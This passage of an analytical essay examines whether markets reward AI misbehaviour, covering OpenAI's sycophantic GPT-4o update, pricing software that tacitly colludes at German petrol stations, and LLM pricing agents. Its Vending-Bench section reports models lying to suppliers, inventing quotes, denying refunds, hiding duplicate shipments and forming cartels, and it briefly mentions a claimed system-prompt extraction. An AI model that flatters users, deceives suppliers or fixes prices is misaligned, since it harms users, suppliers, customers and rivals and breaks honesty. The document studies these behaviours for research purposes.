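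That niche may matter more to companion apps and role-play platforms than to other businesses. Kireyev points out that they receive many risky requests and usually rent their models from another company. They can't change how often a model refuses, but they can switch to one that refuses less. Kireyev's method, which costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, lets them estimate how many conversations they lose per refusal. Kireyev warns that a company could use the same estimates to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

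A company that judged its models only by how long people kept talking could end up rewarding worse behaviour than compliance. Kireyev mentions experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which users stayed longer when a companion app answered their goodbye with emotional manipulation, a form of aggression towards the app's own users.

### What a dislike of refusals implies

All of these studies give developers a reason to make models refuse less. The harm to outsiders depends on which refusals developers remove. A developer can start with requests for jokes and questions about video games, which make up much of what models refuse and are harmless to answer. It can also train the model to explain its refusals more fully and engage with the user's request. Among the ethical refusals in Pasch's data, those that did so won more votes, although they differed from the others in other ways too.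 Both changes would please users without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Some refusals protect outsiders at the user's expense. A model that refuses to write fake reviews for a café owner, for example, protects the café's customers and rivals. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. This is weak evidence that users would reward a model for helping them harm others, because the participants were acting and the researchers had made sure that no reply contained anything harmful. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits involved real stakes, but it came from a single buyer with unusual needs.

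None of these experiments tested an agent that deceives outsiders on its own initiative. The café's owner may be annoyed when the agent refuses to write fake reviews, but she wouldn't necessarily be pleased to learn that it had invented a rival offer when she had only asked for cheaper beans. She might worry about her reputation with the supplier, or about what else the agent makes up. Users who dislike refusals want an agent that does what they ask, and it can do that without lying if they never ask it to lie.

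However, we can't use reactions to refusals to measure the market pressure on an honest agent that never refuses anything. If it bargains with true figures and gets a 5 per cent discount, while a lying agent gets 10 per cent, the honest agent looks like a worse negotiator.

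## The flattering GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

A model can fail its users by agreeing too readily, even if it never refuses a request. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or useful is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI and its staff have since explained in some detail how users' approval helped make the model sycophantic. Outsiders rarely learn this much about how a commercial model acquired a trait.

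### From launch to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the update's release to 24 and 25 April. The updated model praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

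Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their feedback and usage with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy to check this. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

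Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a good idea that it was accepting sycophancy in return for users' approval.

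The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update also went against OpenAI's stated intentions.

### How users' approval changed the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form, an answer's total score is

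R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score on one signal, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and each w is the weight OpenAI gives it.

Adding one signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours candour. OpenAI then adds users' ratings with a weight of 30 per cent. The candid answer scores 0.4 on these ratings and the flattering one scores 0.9, which brings their totals to 0.68 and 0.69. Training now favours flattery, even though nobody chose that outcome.

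The April update added such a signal, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's own instructions to the model may also have been a more direct cause of the flattery. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated model's system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If the prompt is genuine, that instruction led to some of the flattery.

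OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences since before April. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Someone who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Early versions with a lot of this training did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on Chatbot Arena.

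Users' approval rose while measured capability barely changed, which is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about market selection. But the answers may have improved in ways that science tests would miss, such as clearer writing.

Users' approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it to everyone. The process resembled a small market in which versions competed for users and the company copied the winner, except that users paid nothing extra and did not choose their version.

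The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and programming, and the company wanted to keep those gains.

### Experiments on flattering advice

The HH version differed from other versions in several ways, so its success in the A/B tests can't show how much users liked the flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that isolated flattery.

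The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48 percentage points more often than humans, who approved 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other users had judged that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The Decoder describes one person who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up, while the most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

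These rates include only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For the general questions, that was a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model, so the models may have been less one-sided across all their answers than in the ones counted.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how a flattering response changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with a critical one.

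| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

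All of these effects were statistically significant. In the live chat, they were a 13 per cent increase in willingness to return and a 10 per cent decrease in willingness to repair the conflict. The effects on people's judgement of the conflict did not depend on the reply's tone or supposed source.

The experiments had no balanced adviser, which is a more serious limitation. Both chatbots in the live chat were versions of GPT-4o, one told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants may have liked the flattering chatbot partly because the other criticised them whatever they had done. Some may also have been in the right, in which case they were not wrong to be less willing to apologise. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took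 neutral replies as approval.

Because the two chatbots used the same model, differences in capability are unlikely to explain the result. But participants only said they would return, after one conversation they were paid to have. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded people actually returning, though to a version with several changes at once. Together, the two sources are fairly strong evidence that flattery wins users in the short run.

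This casts some doubt on the idea that customers will punish an agent for deceiving them. A sycophantic model seems very compliant, but someone who asks for advice hasn't asked for false reassurance and may not recognise it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. A model that is eager to please its user can therefore be bad for both the user and the people around them.

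### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Other users objected mainly to losing the choice of model. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wanted.

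*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger analysis, also found that the dispute was partly about OpenAI's conduct. Of the posts the researchers could classify, 8,548 (15 per cent) concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar number concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

Few of the protesters said they missed being flattered. They tended to describe GPT-4o as warm and its successors as cold, and warmth differs from sycophancy. In the experiment that varied tone, a flattering reply made people significantly more willing to return, but a warm one did not. A single reply can't reproduce months of conversation, but friendliness without agreement may be less effective at winning these users back.

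It is also unclear how much the newer models had changed. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no known published study had tested whether the protesters' complaints were accurate as of March 2026. The paper compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that the difference between them was not in empathy.

There is little evidence on flattery in the newest models. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model approved of users far more often than people did. So OpenAI had not eliminated the problem by replacing GPT-4o, but these results can't show whether the models of late 2026 are better.

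OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, so most people couldn't choose it. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions. That takes more effort than posting a hashtag, so it is better evidence of demand, though from a small group.

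GPT-4o also influenced its successors through OpenAI's decisions. The company said that feedback from the model's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Researchers could test whether the newer models also inherited any sycophancy by giving old and new versions the same requests for advice.

### Engagement targets after the rollback

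After withdrawing HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, though it still had commercial reasons to care about daily use.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals", as Schechner and colleagues reported.

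Those signals include the kind of feedback that contributed to the problem in April. According to the article Low reposted, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review and safety testing. If these safeguards work, the company can learn what users find helpful without rewarding flattery. But Altman's memo shows that a developer can remove a trait and then face pressure to restore the conditions that produced it.

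OpenAI's own research gives a reason to be wary of daily use as a measure of success. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that relies on this measure could mistake some of its unhappiest users for satisfied ones.

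We can't tell from ChatGPT's growth whether the less flattering GPT-5 drove customers away. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Decoder reported that Altman told employees in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month. In the meantime, Google had released a popular image generator and a strong new model, and OpenAI had updated its own models several times.

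### Was the backlash a market signal?

Dissatisfied customers can leave a supplier or complain to it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Lai uses this distinction to explain the #keep4o protests. The April backlash was also mainly voice. OpenAI mentions complaints but no cancellations in its two accounts, and its usage data from before the launch favoured the new version, HH. A company that looked only at daily use would probably have kept it.

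Complaints can still be a market signal, since a company may expect complaining customers to leave or to discourage others from signing up. OpenAI also had reasons for withdrawing the update that weren't purely commercial, including the risk to users' mental health and the conflict with its own guidelines. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

It is also unclear whether flattery would have lost customers in the long run. A compliment that pleases someone in a short test may irritate them by the twentieth time, which fits OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The public reaction also gave users reason to doubt the praise they received, because screenshots of absurd praise were circulating. However, the loudest critics may simply have had different tastes from the users in the A/B tests. HH was available to everyone for only about three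 days, which was too short to see whether subscribers would leave.

In August, OpenAI also gave in to complaints from people who wanted a flattering model back. Public pressure had pushed the company in opposite directions within four months.

The users whom sycophancy harms most may be the least likely to object, because someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion has no complaint about the answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed in each case, but by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Lawsuits can make such harm expensive for a developer even when users were satisfied, but they come months after the damage.

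The complaints in April worked best against flattery that anyone could recognise in a screenshot. In response, OpenAI withdrew the updated version, HH, within days, but it put hundreds of millions of users back on the earlier version, GG, which was more subtly sycophantic.

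## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Unlike ChatGPT's users, who chose to talk to the model that flattered them, drivers at a petrol station have no say in the software that sets the price, so they are outsiders. Germany's petrol market is one of the few real markets where economists have been able to estimate which sellers used such software, how it behaved and how much more those sellers earned, in this case per litre.

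This software became widely available in 2017, before AI agents built on language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of its effects. Two of the four economists behind it, Clark and Ershov (2023), also summarised the accepted paper in an article with the same title. They explain that the programs use data on rivals' prices, sales and costs to look for the prices that earn the most. Many use reinforcement learning, so they tend to repeat whatever has worked before. Vendors say that most customers let the software run without intervening.

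### How the researchers identified adopters

No public record shows which stations bought the software. But since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which shares the data so that apps can direct drivers to the cheapest petrol. Assad and colleagues searched these records for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in ways that the software could explain. They used four markers:

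- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes;
- how it responded to jumps in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

For each marker, the researchers found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. One such break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market. The method will have misclassified some stations, and they had no list of buyers to check it against.

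As in most field data, the adopters may also have been better run than other stations. In simplified form, the researchers wanted to estimate β in

margin = β × adoption + station effect + time effect + other factors

where the margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale price. If good management is among the "other factors" and also leads to adoption, β will include some of its effect.

Their solution was an instrumental variable, something that influences adoption but has no other connection to margins. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. When many of a brand's stations switch, its headquarters has probably subsidised the software, which gives each manager a reason to adopt that is unrelated to conditions at her own station. The estimates would be misleading if headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. A draft of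 the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because the software needs broadband, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

### Margins rose only where every station adopted

On average, adoption increased margins by roughly 15 per cent. The effect depended on the competition:

| Stations in the local market | Which of them adopted | Effect on margins |
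|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some, but not all | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

The published study combines markets of two and three stations. The 2021 draft reported two-station markets separately and found the same pattern, with no change when one station adopted the software and a rise of about 38 per cent when both did.

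The pattern is more certain than the size of the effect. MSI's description of a 2024 talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, puts the effect at 30 per cent in markets where every station adopted the software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* quotes 28 per cent for pairs of stations, from a 2020 working paper that the published version has replaced.

Stations without competitors help rule out capability as a confounder. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better, it should have helped these stations too, but in the draft, their highest prices even fell. The software therefore seems to have raised margins by weakening competition.

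Pricing software could keep prices high without any agreement between stations. In an invented example, two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €500. One cuts its price by 2 cents and wins 2,000 litres a day from the other, so it earns €560. Once the other station matches the cut, each sells 5,000 litres at 8 cents and earns €400. If matching takes a week, the first station earns an extra €420 before its profit falls. If matching takes five minutes, it earns almost nothing extra, and a program that learns from its results will stop making such cuts.

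The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Where all of them had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

### The delay before margins rose

According to the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. If vendors had programmed the software to keep prices high, margins should have risen sooner. The delay suggests that the programs learned from experience that undercutting was unprofitable.

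Simulations by Calvano and colleagues had already shown that this could happen. They measured how far learning programs moved from competition towards a cartel, using

Δ = (π − πᶜ) / (πᵐ − πᶜ)

where π is the programs' profit, πᶜ the profit under normal competition and πᵐ the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. A replication, *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), confirmed that the programs reach a Δ of 70 to 90 per cent, though learning can take them a long time.

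The delay may reflect the time the software took to learn, but managers may instead have needed months to trust it and stop overriding it, or vendors may have changed it in the meantime. The draft's data end in December 2018, so they include only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

The researchers couldn't inspect the programs or see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same one. If neighbours had, the vendor's software could have coordinated their prices directly. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or petrol brand.

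### Sweden, online shops and a laboratory

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better adoption data for Sweden, with records of which program each station used between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. After they adopted it, their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This suggests that pricing AI doesn't always raise margins. It is consistent with the German result for markets where every station adopts, because with so few stations using AI, most of those that did probably faced rivals without it. Most Swedish stations used simpler programs with fixed rules. In two-station markets, programs responded to price cuts faster than human managers did, as in Germany.

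*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that online sellers, by contrast, at first cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using automatic pricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent. Vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs, and the study found these effective. The vendors designed this way of softening competition, whereas the German programs may have learned theirs.

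People may also decline to use such software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The experiment found only limited evidence that this led to collusion. Studies that assign the software to every seller leave out this choice.

### Language models as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would also keep prices high, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two GPT-4 agents each sold one product for 300 rounds in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

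qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (1 + exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ))

where p is a seller's price, a is the quality of the products, and μ is how different customers consider them. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. In the standard version, a is 2, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers who compete normally would then charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

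Each agent saw past prices and profits and its own notes from earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could not talk to each other. One version of the instructions warned against actions that would undermine profitability. Another reminded the agent that charging less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices in the final 50 rounds were above the competitive level under both versions but higher under the first, so an owner could raise prices with an instruction that looks innocent.

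Language models may also not need the year that the German software seems to have spent learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that they are already trained and can start setting prices without lengthy practice in a particular market.

Later experiments differ on how robust the result is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical agents sustained high prices when they gave a lot of weight to future profits, but that differences between the agents weakened the effect. Results with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, were in the same direction. The agents also responded to a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion, which an owner couldn't give to the older kind of learning program.

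Differences between the models did not always help, however. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger could set a high price and the smaller would follow. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Models from two developers may be about equally patient, so using different suppliers would not necessarily protect customers.

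All these markets had very few sellers and no customers who could complain or organise. The results show that language models can reach high prices without being told to collude, but not how often they do so in real shops.

### Who gains and who pays

The software at the German stations did what its owners wanted, at drivers' expense. It didn't lie to drivers or exceed its permissions, so the study provides no evidence about deception. It does support the narrower claim that a real market can reward software for taking advantage of outsiders. Rival stations also earned higher margins, so they had no reason to object.

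The study doesn't show that the software spread because it raised margins. Most adopters switched in 2017, before margins had risen, so they must have bought it for other reasons, such as brand subsidies, saved labour or the vendors' promises. A station that adopted alone gained nothing, and even a pair that both adopted would still have seen no benefit six months later. To show selection, researchers would need to find that stations in high-margin markets renewed their contracts more often, or that other stations later copied them.

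Higher margins don't always mean higher profits, because a station that charges more may sell less fuel. But if every nearby station raises its price, drivers have to travel farther for cheaper fuel, so the stations probably kept most of the gain.

### What competition law punishes

Competition law could make this behaviour unprofitable, but it mostly targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that most countries' laws would not prohibit a firm from adopting pricing software on its own, even if the programs then learned to keep prices high.

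American cases have concentrated on software that pools rivals' confidential data. The best known concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* lists the main settlements, in which neither RealPage nor the landlords admitted liability:

- In November 2025, RealPage agreed with the Justice Department to accept a court-appointed monitor and stop selling programs that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or from active leases.
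- In the same month, 26 property firms settled with tenants for $141.8 million, of which Greystar, one of the largest, paid $50 million. The other 25 paid an average of about $3.7 million.
- Greystar paid another $7 million to nine states and promised not to use programs that base their recommendations on competitors' sensitive data.

The Justice Department has since proposed similar terms for Willow Bridge, another large apartment manager. According to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the terms would also bar the company's own pricing tools from using non-public data, even from its other properties.

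Courts disagree about how much proof of an agreement to require. A federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas casino hotels because they were free to ignore the software's recommendations. The guests asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the decision (Brenner, *From The Strip To SCOTUS*, 2026). On 29 July, another appeals court revived similar claims against hotels in Atlantic City. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* explains that even this more sceptical court seemed to require an allegation that the software pooled confidential data.

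US state laws add to the risk. California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 to ban the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. New York and Connecticut have also passed laws on algorithmic pricing, and in 2026 New Jersey passed one on rent-setting software and another on surveillance pricing.

These penalties reduce the reward for sharing confidential data through a common vendor. They would do much less to deter the behaviour that Assad and colleagues inferred, because each German station could learn from prices that the government requires its rivals to publish. Pricing software could therefore learn not to compete even if its vendor removed all confidential data from it.

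Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, proposed that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, the law could make firms prove that their software had not contributed to an infringement. The law could then also extend liability to the software's suppliers. Language models would be harder to test because a regulator would need the owner's exact instructions as well as the model. Fish and colleagues changed the prices by rewording a sentence in the instructions.

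## Simulated vending machine businesses

The language models in those pricing experiments could do little except set a price. An agent that runs a whole business can also lie to suppliers, ignore complaints and make secret deals with rivals. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests what models do with these opportunities by having them run simulated vending machine businesses. Some of the models that lied earned a lot of money. The results don't establish the claim in several news reports that these models won by cheating, mainly because the models tested also differed in how well they could run a business.

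### How the simulation works

In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible by running a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, keep the machine stocked, set prices, pay a daily fee and handle refund requests. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and deliveries may be late or fail. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

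The agent runs the business for a year, and Andon instructs it to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" by the end. The score is the final balance, averaged over several runs, so a lie that gets a discount raises it and a refund lowers it. An agent that lies to a supplier is arguably obeying its principal, like the agent of the café owner who wanted cheaper beans by any means, while one that stays honest and earns less has put restraint ahead of its instructions.

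A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because competition for the same customers tends to reduce what each agent earns. GPT-6 Sol, for example, averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena.

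### Results from February to September 2026

Most of the single-player balances below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

| Model and month of test | Average balance alone | Arena result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
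| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | $8,017 | – | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | – | Ahead of Opus 4.7 | Reportedly clean |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Much less than Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Less than Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
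| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | 2nd of 3 | Invented quotes, ignored refunds, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | 1st of 3 | Broke 2 truces, paid more refunds |
| Kimi K3 (July) | – | 3rd of 3 | Broke 1 truce |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $15,515 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | 1st of 3 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | 2nd of 3 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
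| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | 3rd of 3 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively" from them. It had ordered from competitors too, and the claim got it a 40 per cent price cut, according to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon's findings. The model also made up low quotes for crisps. It agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay, explaining that "every dollar matters".

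Inc. reported that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 emailed rivals to propose charging $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* says the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Some of its other tactics were merely tough, such as raising its Kit Kat price by 75 per cent when a rival ran out, which many honest shopkeepers would also do.

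The lies and the cartel harmed suppliers, customers and rivals, all of them outside the business. The machine's owner would have had no reason to complain unless someone sued.

GPT-5.5 is the best example of a restrained model doing well. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman's company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon's results. Andon's later tests partly support him. GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, and in the June games it never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

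Fable 5 returned to the deception that Opus 4.8 had mostly dropped. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it told a supplier about a nonexistent "competing distributor quoting lower". It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games, Fable 5 started every cartel but finished last.

Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and it also proposed coordination in more than twice as large a share of them. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. Even this sample is small, and if the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

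In September, none of the three new models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 still earned less than Opus 5 had. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they sent the same shipment twice. It earned more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, and slightly less in the Arena.

In these rankings, models that lied more didn't consistently finish higher or lower. Opus 4.7 lied and lost to GPT-5.5, which reportedly didn't lie. Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7, which lied more than it did, but then finished ahead of Fable 5, which also lied more than it did. Differences in ability could easily explain all of these results.

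### Did honesty cost Opus 4.8 money?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Apart from price fixing, Andon found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview. A reader could conclude that Opus 4.8 earned less because it was more honest. But most of its mistakes had little to do with honesty:

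| What Opus 4.8 did | Could honesty explain it? |
|---|---|
| Sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 did | No. An honest buyer can refuse to pay a fraudster |
| Accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated | Partly, if Opus 4.7 got its discounts by lying |
| Often left its machine mostly empty | No |
| Charged far more than its rivals for Coke, even after sales stopped | No |
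| Rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run | No |

Some of these mistakes were expensive. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a wholesaler's "membership", over 80 per cent of Opus 4.7's average year-end balance.

Andon also found a technical reason for the poor results. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run it has to replace older material with summaries, which lose detail. At "Max", the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to summarise more than twice as often. When Andon ran it at "High" instead, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Unless the lower setting also made the model less honest, poor memory caused a good part of the shortfall.

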